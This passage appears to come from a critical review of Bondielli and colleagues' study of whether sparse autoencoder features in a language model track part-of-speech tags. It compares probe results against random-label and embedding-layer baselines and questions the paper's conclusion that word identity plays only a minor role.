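They also respond to many words that are not nouns. Judging by the paper's figures, about three of the 17 groups fire on a typical noun, verb or preposition. In short test sentences such as "I see the dog", the groups had an average recall of 94% but a precision of only 19%. Some apparent pronoun features turned out to respond to position. They fired on "I" at the start of a sentence, but when the researchers put "1." in front, they fired on the number instead.

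Combining the groups works better than using each one alone. A probe given only the 498 features in all the groups reached about 87% accuracy, compared with 24% with random features in their place. So the selected features are useful for tagging, but features for several hundred common words would also do much better than random ones.

The next table compares probes on all the sparse features with the baselines. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 17 tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

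| Input to the probe | Labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, layer 30 | real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Original representation, layer 30 | real | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Embedding layer | real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Sparse features, layer 30 | random for each word type | 0.54 | 0.42 |

(The paper's text gives 0.97 as the macro-F1 for sparse features, but only the table's 0.78 fits the gap it reports.)

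Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the gap between 0.88 and 0.54 that word identity plays a minor role. The gap rules out memorised labels as the full explanation, but the embedding layer scores equally well, so word-level category could explain the rest.

A feature that fires on hundreds of nouns helps a probe predict "noun" but does little to help it recall the random label assigned to each of those words. The probe would therefore be more accurate on real tags than on random labels even if the feature fired on "walk" in every sentence, whether the word was a noun or a verb.

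Although the embedding layer scored equally well, the two probes may have tagged different tokens correctly. The sparse features might do better on ambiguous words and worse on others. Bondielli and colleagues' analysis gives some reason to doubt this, since they found that verb features also fire on nouns with the same form, as in "to drink" and "the drink". Features for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions overlap too, partly because of words such as "after" and "since". But the researchers' measure of overlap counts any activation above zero, so it would include a verb feature that fires strongly on "to drink" and only faintly on "the drink". Such a feature would still carry information about the sentence.
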